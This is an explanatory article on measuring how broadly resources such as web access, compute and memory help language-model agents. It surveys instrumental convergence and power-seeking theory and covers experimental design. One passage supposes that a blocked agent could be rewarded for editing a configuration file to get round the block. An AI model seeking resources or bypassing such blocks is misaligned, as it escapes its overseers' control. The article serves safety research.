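# Measuring how broadly a resource helps across a distribution of agentic tasks

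## What is being measured, and why

Convergent usefulness is usefulness for a wide range of goals or tasks. Money is an example for people, because it helps with almost any project. In AI research, the term applies to resources that an AI system may have or lack while it works, such as documents, permission to run programs, computing time or stored notes. Researchers can measure how broadly a resource helps by giving it to a system on some attempts, withholding it on others, and comparing the scores across many tasks. Interest in this measurement comes mainly from AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers in that field have long argued that capable systems will tend to seek whatever helps with most goals, almost regardless of what their own goals are.

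### Agents, trajectories and rewards

The systems in question are language-model agents. A large language model takes in text and puts out text. On its own, it has no memory between calls and stops after one answer, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It can write a request to run a command, but other software, called the harness, has to carry the request out. The harness sends the model its instructions, runs the requested commands, puts the results into the next prompt, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

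Hugging Face uses "harness" for the loop that runs the model and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything other than the model. The broad sense suits measurement better, because a researcher who gives an agent a resource nearly always does so by changing something outside the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Any figure for what a resource adds is therefore specific to that pairing, and may well change if the same model is given a different harness.

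Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in a Python program. One of the program's tests fails because the latest release of an outside library renamed a function that the program calls. The agent opens the failing test, searches the code for the call, edits a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. If its harness allows web access, it can find the new name in the release notes in a step or two. Otherwise, it has to read the library's source code on disk or guess.

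The complete record of one such attempt, with every command, result and piece of reasoning, is a trajectory. At the end a grader scores the attempt, and the score is the reward. For coding tasks the grader is usually a program. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, an attempt passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The agent's own claim of success doesn't affect the score. Anthropic gives the similar example of an agent that books flights, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it booked the flight. Other rewards come from human preferences or from a second model acting as judge, and some schemes give a score at every step.

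An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next. The same agent might pass one task nine times in ten and another only half the time, so a single run is a poor measure of performance. It is better to compare expected reward, the average reward over many attempts at the same task.

Developers use rewards to train agents as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the model as a learnable policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes how,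 for tasks that take many steps, training optimises the total return of the whole trajectory rather than the quality of a single response.

That affects what an agent learns about its resources. Suppose the coding agent tries the library bug eight times and passes three. A common method scores each attempt against the group average, here 3/8, so each success counts for +5/8 and each failure for −3/8. Every step in a successful attempt is then reinforced equally, so a pointless web search gets as much credit as the decisive one. Over many attempts, credit and blame assigned by coincidence tend to cancel out. On balance, the agent learns to search more often only if it scores higher on average when it searches than when it does something else at the same point.

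### What counts as a resource

A resource is anything an agent can have more or less of that may change how well it does a task. This definition is deliberately broad. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which an agent's resources determine which actions it can take, and notes that these resources can include technology as well as energy and matter. For an agent that works inside a computer, the most important resources are information, permissions, compute and memory.

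Information might be a file of documentation for the library, in the folder where the coding agent works. Permissions determine what the agent may do. An agent that may edit files but not run code cannot test its repair before submitting it. Compute is the processing the agent may use. Harnesses often cap it by limiting the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A low limit may force the agent to submit its first repair when a higher one would let it try five.

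Memory is whatever carries over from earlier steps. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so on a long task the harness may have to cut old text to make room for new. Suppose the agent writes in a notes file that renaming the call did not fix the second test. If it can reopen that file forty steps later, it doesn't have to try the same fix again.

These kinds overlap. Web access is formally a permission, since the harness either allows or blocks requests, but most of its value to the coding agent comes from the information it provides. The term "web access" also covers resources of different sizes. A search tool that returns ten links is a smaller resource than one that opens full pages, and both are smaller than an open connection through which the agent can install software. Anyone who reports that web access helped needs to say which of these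 the agent had.

The definition does not guarantee that a resource helps. A real coding agent may find a five-year-old forum answer, follow it, and break a program that it would have repaired by reading the source. Theoretical results that rule out such harm assume agents that choose optimally. In formal models of decision-making, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the value of information is the expected value of the best decisions made with it, minus that of the best decisions made without it. This value can never be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore what it has learned. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly argue that resources are never detrimental, since they only add to an agent's freedom of action. Real agents don't always choose optimally, so only measurement can show whether a resource helps or harms them.

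### Why breadth matters

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of almost any design would show certain "basic drives", including a tendency to acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom accepted the idea but objected to the word "drive". He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though doing so is useful for many of the goals people have in modern societies.

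In his own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which it values as means. He claims that attaining any of several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides resources, his candidates are self-preservation, the preservation of the agent's present goals, cognitive enhancement (in which he includes many kinds of information) and better technology.

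The thesis combines a claim about usefulness with a prediction about behaviour. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) calls it foundational to current discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Philosophers still dispute the thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but suspects that the claim may be of little use for prediction. He reports that two others are more sceptical. Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but denies that power-seeking is one of them, and Thorstad argues that the existing mathematical results do not show what their proponents think they show.

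Measurements on tasks provide evidence about the claim of usefulness. Each task, with its reward, stands in for a goal, and the agent's environment stands in for a situation. The substitution is imperfect because a task is an assignment, and the agent might not have its reward as a final goal. Formal measures that average over many possible goals are closer to Bostrom's wording, but they require choosing a distribution of goals, and nobody knows what goals future agents will have. A developer does know which tasks an agent trains on and how often each comes up.

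Broad usefulness could also shape behaviour through training, even if the agent never reasons from ends to means. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) propose the heuristic that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Varied training tasks break many accidental correlations. If all of a coding agent's training tasks came from one project, for example, editing a certain file might correlate with reward, and adding a second project would break that link. But Ngo and colleagues observe that many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them.

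Suppose a model is trained on a thousand kinds of task in equal proportion. Searching the web raises the pass rate by ten percentage points on 600 of them, and a tool for reading one obscure file format raises it by ten points on six. Other things equal, training favours searching on a hundred times as many kinds of task as it favours using the file tool. The tasks where searching helps also have little in common, so a general tendency to search would explain the rewards more simply than hundreds of separate habits, whereas one narrow habit is enough to explain the rewards for using the file tool.

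This remains a hypothesis. Ngo and colleagues proposed their version in a position paper about systems far more capable than those of its day, and in the key sentence they claim only that this "could" happen. A coding agent that benefits from searching on most tasks might learn to seek web access where it has none, to search whenever a search tool is present, or to search only when an outside library seems to have changed. These dispositions could all earn about the same reward in training, and a measurement of usefulness cannot distinguish them. Measuring how broadly a resource helps can identify it as something an agent might learn to seek, but finding out whether agents do seek it requires evidence about how trained agents behave.

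### Three questions for a measurement

To measure how broadly web access helps the coding agent, a researcher has to determine how much it adds on a given task, which tasks to count and how to weight them, and whether the gain comes from having access or from the act of getting it.

How much it adds is a difference between two averages. The researcher runs the agent on the library bug many times with access and many times without, and holds everything else fixed: the model, the rest of the harness, the token budget, the files on disk. The per-task effect is then

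effect = expected reward with the resource − expected reward without it.

If the agent passed 14 of 20 attempts with access and 9 of 20 without (invented figures), the estimate would be 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. It matters that everything else stays fixed, because the agent's other resources can change the effect. If the library's documentation had already been in the folder, web access might have added nothing. An effect therefore holds for a stated agent with stated other resources, and readers may misinterpret it if those are left out.

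Measuring a resource's effect on a single bug doesn't show how broadly the resource helps. Suppose that web access adds 0.25 on every task that involves a recently changed library, and nothing on other tasks, such as correcting a loop that stops one item too early. The mean effect is 0.125 in a collection where library tasks make up half the total, but 0.0125 where they make up a twentieth. A claim that a resource is useful on average therefore needs to specify the mix of tasks. For a researcher who wants to know what training rewards, the natural weights are those of the training mixture, meaning the tasks the agent trains on and the proportion of each kind. A public benchmark may have very different proportions. The mean also doesn't show how many tasks a resource helps with. An effect of 0.25 on half the tasks gives the same mean as an effect of 0.125 on all of them, though the second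 resource helps on twice as many tasks.

In the comparison so far, the researcher gives the agent access at the start. A large effect shows that access is worth having, but the agent might still not gain by seeking it, since seeking it can take time, use up the token budget or fail. If the agent must ask a supervisor to unblock the web, and the supervisor agrees half the time, then access worth 0.25 is worth 0.125 to an agent that hasn't yet asked, before subtracting anything for the wait. Bostrom similarly says that an agent might prefer less knowledge when knowledge takes time and effort to acquire.

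Whether an agent is given a resource or has to obtain it matters for training, because reinforcement can strengthen only what the agent does in its attempts. An agent whose harness always supplies web access earns reward by searching, but never by obtaining access. An agent that starts out blocked may earn reward by asking the supervisor for access, or by editing a configuration file to get round the block. Training therefore makes different behaviour more likely in each agent, even if web access is equally useful to both.

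## The value of a resource averaged over many possible goals

Theorists have studied an idealised version of this measurement. They replace the suite of tasks with a set of possible goals, and the real agent with one that always acts optimally. They then prove results about how much a resource would help such an agent, or how likely the agent would be to choose it.

### Resources as freedom of action

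In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it allots there, and they may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns each region's final state a utility, a number for how much it values that state, and follows a feasible strategy with the highest total utility.

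An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region h might still go there for resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action that returns the resources it relies on and yields some new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and later produces more. They prove that if a cheap lunch in h needs only resources that an optimal strategy leaves spare, then some optimal strategy extracts resources from h. The result is weak because the agent may gain nothing from those resources.

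A second theorem adds the condition that the new resources make possible a strategy elsewhere that beats the best one available without them. Every optimal strategy then extracts resources from h. A third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about h, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the state of h could matter to the agent.

A toy example illustrates the theorems. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent tries to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region. It can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose region h has a weight of zero and holds four usable bits, while the other regions contain four 0s. The agent burns all four bits in h and uses the energy to turn the four 0s into 1s. If h has a positive weight, the agent still interferes with it, setting bits there to 1 where it can and burning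 the rest.

The theorems show that an optimal agent takes a resource if it is useful for the agent's goals and easy enough to acquire, but not how many goals meet that condition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no practical algorithm can literally maximise expected utility in a realistic environment, and that their model cannot show when a more limited agent would start to behave this way.

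### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average over goals explicitly. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function R gives each state a number and stands for a goal. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits, and a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Let V(s, R) be the highest expected total that any policy can earn from state s. Then

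POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)].

The average is over reward functions drawn from a stated distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front converts a total over infinitely many steps into roughly a reward per step. Without it, the average would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In a terminal state the agent can only stay where it is, so V = R(s)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(s) leaves γR(s)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R(s). The average of R(s) is 1/2, so the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2.

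Now suppose the agent can either stay in its current state forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. From the next step on, it earns the larger of the two rewards every time, and the same algebra leaves just that larger reward. The larger of two uniform draws is below x only if both draws are, which has probability x², so its average, and therefore the state's POWER, is 2/3 at any discount rate.

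Under the same assumptions, a state with n lasting options has a POWER of n/(n + 1). A third option raises POWER to 3/4 and a fourth to 4/5, so each new option adds less than the one before. POWER also depends on whether the options last. Turner and colleagues include a state from which the agent can visit a neighbour but must come straight back. When γ is close to 1, its POWER is about 7/12, halfway between the values for one lasting option (1/2) and two (2/3).

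A difference in POWER is a weighted mean effect, with reward functions in place of tasks and an optimal agent in place of a real one. Suppose an agent has only the first lasting option, and a resource gives it the second. The mean effect is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, but the resource helps with only half of the reward functions, for which the gain averages 1/3. For the rest, the new option is worse, so the agent ignores it and gains nothing.

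These figures depend on the uniform distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that if only the terminal state carries a reward, it has the highest POWER. To get a result that doesn't rest on one distribution, they consider every way of swapping which states get which rewards. Suppose one state has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. The state with two options has more POWER than the terminal state in two cases, when the reward is on either of those options, and less in one, when the reward is on the terminal state. In all other cases the two tie. Turner and colleagues prove that a state whose options include a copy of another state's options has more POWER than that other state in at least as many cases as it has less.

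The count gives every swap equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some of these reward functions may be more likely in practice than others, because designers usually try to specify a good one.

An optimal agent also doesn't always go to the state with more POWER. In another example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions. This is possible because POWER is a mean over goals, so the action that leads to higher POWER can be the better choice for fewer of them.

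An appendix relaxes the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. Some policy would have a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore replace the best possible policy with a function that takes a reward function and returns the policy the agent would actually follow, informally the best one it knows about.

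Replacing the optimal agent with one that learns by trial and error can reverse a ranking. For example, two rooms might each have an astronomical number of buttons. In the left room, half the buttons lead to one final state and half to another. In the right room, one button leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards and in the limit as γ approaches 1, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the left room and 3/4 in the right. The learning agent will almost certainly have missed the two special buttons, so it has a POWER of 2/3 in the left room but only 1/2 in the right.

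### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree and cares only about the final outcome, rather than a steady stream of rewards along the way. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. The distribution of utility functions must treat all outcomes alike, leave every kind of utility function possible, and assign zero probability to complete indifference between outcomes.

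He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A way of ranking positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

The simplest notion of power is inclusion, where one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Power in this sense is strictly convergent because the best lottery in the larger set is at least as good for every agent and better for some, while agents that gain nothing from the extra lotteries choose between the sets at random. It isn't absolutely convergent, because those indifferent agents sometimes choose the smaller set.

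Interiority is a stricter condition because it requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes. In position A, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. In position B, it can give any one of them 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. An agent that wants only the first outcome gets it with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. An agent that wants only to avoid the first outcome succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75. Every agent with any preference among the outcomes does better in B, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might work like this, but grants that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that they help with every end.

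Real choices rarely fit either notion, because most options close off something that another leaves open. Permuted inclusion is more flexible because it depends only on the pattern of probabilities, not on which outcomes an agent can bring about. By this definition, one position gives at least as much power as another if relabelling the outcomes would make the second position's lotteries a subset of the first's.

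This notion is only weakly convergent. Suppose option 1 gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while option 2 lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels X and Y turns option 1 into the first lottery in option 2, so option 2 gives strictly more power. But agents that prefer X to Y choose option 1 and those that prefer Y to X choose option 2, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either. Tarsney recovers strict convergence by requiring the relabelled set to lie in the interior of the larger one.

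Many pairs of positions remain unranked, and Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover them all and still be convergent. His proof compares two abilities in a case with four outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one values the first ability at 1 and the second at 5/6. An agent that wants just one outcome values the first at 1/3 and the second at 1/2. Which ability a random agent will probably choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't tell that without knowing more about the agents' goals.

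We can't tell which of two resources is more broadly useful without knowing something about the possible goals. For example, permission to restore deleted files protects a coding agent against one bad outcome, while a larger token budget may raise its chance of one very good outcome.

The proof allows for one extreme case, absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every expected-utility maximiser. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of coming close to absolute power than for agents in a world of many competing powers.

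### Free options and free information

Most of these results rest on a simple fact about maxima. If an agent gains options without losing any, its best option is at least as good as before, because the old best is still available. This holds for every goal, and so for every weighted average over goals. A free resource therefore can't make an optimal agent do worse on any task.

The value of information is less obvious, because information doesn't look like an added option. The statistician I. J. Good proved the corresponding theorem for information in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

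An agent has to choose one of several acts, and can first make an observation that costs nothing. Let f(j, k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. An agent that doesn't look must choose a single act for all results, so the best it can expect is the maximum over j of the sum of f(j, k) over k. An agent that looks can choose the best act for each result, so it can expect the sum over k of the maximum over j. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of a sum:

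sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)].

Suppose the coding agent has two candidates for the new name of a library function, and the first is right with probability 0.6. If it looks nothing up, it uses the first and succeeds 60% of the time. If it instead follows a forum post that gives the right name 80% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.80, a gain of 0.20.

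If the post is right only 55% of the time, the first candidate is still the better choice, whichever one the post names. An optimal agent reads the post, ignores it and still succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that trusts the post succeeds 55% of the time and would have done better without it.

Besides a free observation, the theorem requires that the agent revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best act, and that observing not change the facts on which success depends. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

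Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case in which an agent might even give up resources to avoid information. The agent wants only paperclips, and it chooses whatever it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. Yesterday an infallible predictor gave it 100 paperclips if and only if the predictor foresaw that the agent would hand one back today. If the agent learns what the predictor foresaw, handing one back will look like a pure loss, so it will refuse, and it can infer that it received nothing. If it stays ignorant, it will hand one back and expect to keep 99. If it foresees all this, it will give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and end up with 9.

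### Having a resource and pursuing it

Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his goals. But he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. He therefore asks what an agent with random desires would choose to do.

He assumes that the strength of the agent's desire for each possible world is drawn independently at random, from a distribution symmetric around the same mean for every world. In a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one of them gathers resources.

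With three or more acts, and draws that follow the same normal distribution, the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to produce one world has an expected utility with the same spread as a single draw. An act that is equally likely to produce any of four worlds averages four draws, which halves the spread. Acts with a wider spread more often have the highest expected utility, and also more often have the lowest.

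An agent that makes decisions in several stages has two further biases. In many simple cases it tends to preserve its present desires, because if they changed, it might later pass over what it now wants most. It also tends to favour choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose the agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is the best of the ten for only one in ten random agents, so the other nine agents wait for a later prize.

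Gallow finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources, technology or better cognition. He suggests that improving its own cognition may, if anything, leave more to chance, because an agent can't easily foresee the results. He also warns against reading the bias towards having later choices as a wish to survive. In one of his examples, an agent with random desires is more likely to play a round of Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if the agent lives, than to take a safe option that ends the game.

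Gallow and Tarsney differ partly in what they count as an outcome. Gallow prefers to describe worlds in enough detail to include which act the agent chose. Fixing a bug after acquiring more compute then leads to a different world from fixing the same bug without it, and a random agent might strongly prefer either. Because each world includes the act, one option's outcomes can never include another's. Tarsney's notions of power allow different routes to the same outcome. Task rewards are closer to Tarsney's picture when the grader checks only whether the final tests pass and the route doesn't affect the score.

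Gallow also objects that some definitions make it trivial that power is valuable. If power just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so is the ability to dance the Macarena without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still have consequences, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it.

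How much risk an agent would accept to move from position A to position B above depends on its goal. An agent that wants only the first outcome would accept a chance p of complete failure if 0.8(1 − p) > 0.5, or p < 0.375. An agent that wants only to avoid the first outcome would accept a p of up to about 0.17. Both agents prefer B, but a 0.25 chance of failure would deter only the second. This partly answers Gallow, but it also supports his point that a position's usefulness doesn't determine whether an agent will pursue it.

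### What the theorems leave to measurement

Free resources are rare in practice. A search tool takes up room in the agent's context window even when unused, and each call consumes tokens the agent could have used for another repair. Gallow makes the similar general point that choosing from a larger menu takes more deliberation. Theorems about free options don't give the size of a tool's benefits or drawbacks, but a comparison under a fixed token budget measures their net effect. If search results raise a coding agent's pass rate by ten percentage points and the tokens they use lower it by four (invented figures), the comparison gives a net gain of six points.

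Real agents also misuse resources, as the agent that trusts the 55% forum post does, and researchers have found agents that score worse with extra components than without them. A per-task effect includes any drop in score that such mistakes cause. Like the version of POWER in Turner and colleagues' appendix, it depends on the policy the agent follows, not on the best possible policy.

Finally, developers don't draw tasks at random from all possible goals. A training mixture might consist largely of software repairs, with graders that reward passing tests, so its outcomes are not symmetric. This asymmetry removes the obstacle Tarsney found to a complete ranking. Once researchers state the tasks and their weights, each resource has a single weighted mean effect, and they can compare any two resources, such as file recovery and a larger token budget.

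## Measuring what one resource adds on one task

A weighted mean is only as sound as the per-task effects that go into it. For an amount x of a resource, the effect on one task is

effect(x) = E[R | agent, other resources, x] − E[R | agent, other resources, 0],

where E[R | ...] is the expected reward under the stated conditions. Besides the agent and its other resources, the effect depends on the amount supplied and on how the grader scores an attempt.

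These conditions can greatly change the figure. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, gave models a short written specification of what a faulty program should do. For Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, the specification raised the fraction of hidden tests passed by 0.18 when the model had no other help, but by 0.11 when it also had a planning step and a test report. The gain averaged 0.14 over all combinations of the other resources, or 0.20 when only a program that passed every hidden test earned a reward.

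The same resource can also help one agent and harm another. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory for coding agents, two models received identical records of past work. Both models' results changed in 118 cases, and in 64 of those one model improved while the other got worse. In 61 of the 64, the model that improved was the one that had done worse without the record. Part of that pattern is probably luck, since a model that happens to fail most of its four attempts will tend to do better on the next four with or without the record.

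### Two arms that differ in one thing

The researcher, not the agent, has to decide which attempts get the resource. If the agent decides, it might search the web mainly when a bug is hard, and searching would then look harmful even if it helped. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a study of agents with image tools, compares accuracy on the questions where the agent chose to call a tool, and therefore describes its results as correlational.

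Lyu and colleagues saved 194 failed attempts at short programming problems and made several copies of each. They gave each copy a set combination of resources, and the same model then revised it once, with the same prompt template and output limit. They scored the revisions with different tests from those the model could see. This comparison is clean but covers only one revision. Over a whole trajectory, runs with and without the resource can be matched only at the start, because what the agent sees later depends on what it did earlier.

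Unless compute is the resource under test, both arms also need the same token budget, so that tokens spent on a resource count against it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists what else to hold constant: the model version, sampling settings, prompts, state of the code, tool definitions and permissions, and the versions of the harness and the grader. In one of Jarmak's planned experiments, one arm would have worked on an altered copy of the code, so the two arms would have attempted different tasks under the same name.

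Estimates from a small number of attempts vary widely by chance. With 20 attempts in each arm, the estimated effect of 0.25 in the invented library-bug example has a standard error of about 0.15, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.55. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 180 attempts in each arm. Results vary even when the model's sampling randomness is set to zero. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified in which the score for the whole benchmark had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points at that setting.

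Most studies therefore make a few attempts at each of many tasks and analyse the results in pairs. Let x and y be a task's scores in the two arms. Over n tasks, the variance of the mean difference is

(variance of x + variance of y − 2 × covariance of x and y) / n.

Hard tasks tend to be hard in both arms, so the covariance is usually positive, and subtracting it removes the variation that the arms share. Suppose 100 tasks have scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each arm and a correlation of 0.75 between arms. The standard error is then 0.028. If the researcher treats the arms as unrelated samples, it is 0.057, and reducing it to 0.028 would take 400 tasks.

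On a single task, the researcher can pair attempts that share a starting state or random seed, but must choose the pairs before seeing the results. Even paired designs can leave a lot of uncertainty. With four attempts on each of 111 tasks, *VibeMemBench* reports gains of 1.1 to 4.5 points for four of five models, but all the 95% intervals include zero.

### When the resource contains the answer

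If a documentation file included the finished repair, it would have a large effect, but the experiment would measure the value of copying. Lyu and colleagues had a separate model write each specification from the correct solution. A program then rejected any draft that contained code, a substantial line of the solution, or a test value that the task description didn't already give. Jarmak applies the same principle to memory. Whatever writes the agent's memory must never have access to the correct answers, because freezing the memory afterwards doesn't remove them. For web access, the researcher has to check whether the project's own repair is online and whether the agent opened it.

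An audit for copied text can miss a paraphrase that reveals the repair. Even a specification that passes the audit comes from someone who knew the solution, so its effect shows how much such information would help an agent that had it, not what the agent could find on its own. On bugs in real projects, Lyu and colleagues measured gains of 0.05 to 0.10 from specifications and almost none from code retrieved by automatic search.

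### When the extra text changes behaviour

Adding a document makes the prompt longer, which might affect the agent whatever the document contains. The usual control is a placebo, neutral text of the same length. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the real specification raised scores by 0.180 for Qwen3-14B and 0.124 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The placebo changed them by −0.016 and −0.002, neither distinguishable from zero, so the gain came from the specification's content.

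The placebo needs to be readable prose, because whitespace is harmful in its own right. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), one small model answered 59.1% of exam questions correctly with no padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports drops of up to 20% from padding prompts with whitespace and attributes them to length, but the whitespace itself may have contributed.

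A placebo that looks too much like the resource causes a different problem, because its content can affect what the model does. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model saw worked solutions to unrelated problems, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers matched an answer from one of them. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), an agent given a summary full of invented facts, in the usual format, looked things up 18% more often than it did with no summary. Such placebos can test whether relevance matters, but they are poor for measuring the effect of added length. Both arms should also have the same heading, because in *RealCompanion* (2026), changing only the heading above a set of old messages shifted a model's use of them by 10 to 14 points.

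The per-task effect should include any harm from the extra text, so a placebo helps explain the effect but doesn't replace the comparison with no resource.

### Why memory needs at least three arms

If an agent does better with a notes file that summarises its earlier attempts, the summary might have helped, or the agent might have done just as well with the raw record of those attempts. Jarmak therefore recommends at least three arms: no memory, the memory system, and the raw record. Memory also adds tokens, so a fourth arm with irrelevant text is useful for checking whether extra text alone changes the score. In *VibeMemBench*, three models scored 0.7 to 3.4 points lower with a passage of everyday sentences than with no memory.

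Memory can help only on tasks for which a relevant record exists. Jarmak advises comparing the experimental arms on those tasks and reporting the result for all tasks separately. The result for all tasks matters more for measuring breadth, because an agent will also meet tasks for which its memory holds nothing useful.

*VibeMemBench* kept only tasks on which some record had raised a reference model's pass rate over four attempts. Selecting tasks this way favors lucky results. If a record does nothing and the model passes half the time either way, the model will still score higher with the record in about 36% of such comparisons, and trying several records makes a lucky result more likely. *VibeMemBench* then tested the chosen records on other models without choosing again. This keeps the lucky scores out of the later results, but the tasks are still ones where memory was unusually likely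 to help.

Removing part of a memory can be more informative than removing all of it. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers erased every mention of one technique, smashing rocks to make building blocks, from an agent's memory files. The agent then built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other goals didn't change. Those goals act as a negative control, because if their scores had fallen too, the editing itself might have caused the drop. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same check across sixteen robot tasks and reports much smaller changes on the tasks that don't need the missing component.

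### When removing a tool changes the instructions

When researchers withhold a tool, they usually also delete its description and the format for calling it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated these changes on school mathematics problems with distracting text added. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had a calculator as its only tool.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
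| No tool, ordinary prompt | 85.44 |
| No tool, prompt in tool-calling style | 84.84 |
| Dummy calculator with no useful output | 30.64 |
| Working calculator | 52.08 |

The model scores 21 points higher with the working calculator than with the dummy, but 33 points lower than with the ordinary prompt. The dummy is a poor baseline because the model wastes steps on calls that return nothing useful. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to a similar baseline, in which a model sees a tool's description but may not use the tool. Qwen3-VL, a model that works with images, scored 53.0% with no tool, 40.0% with only the description and 61.2% with a working tool for zooming in. Using the description-only score as the baseline would make the tool appear to add 21 points instead of 8. A baseline for measuring what granting a tool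 adds should leave out both the tool and its description but keep every other instruction. Intermediate conditions, such as a dummy tool or a description alone, then help to explain why the scores differ.

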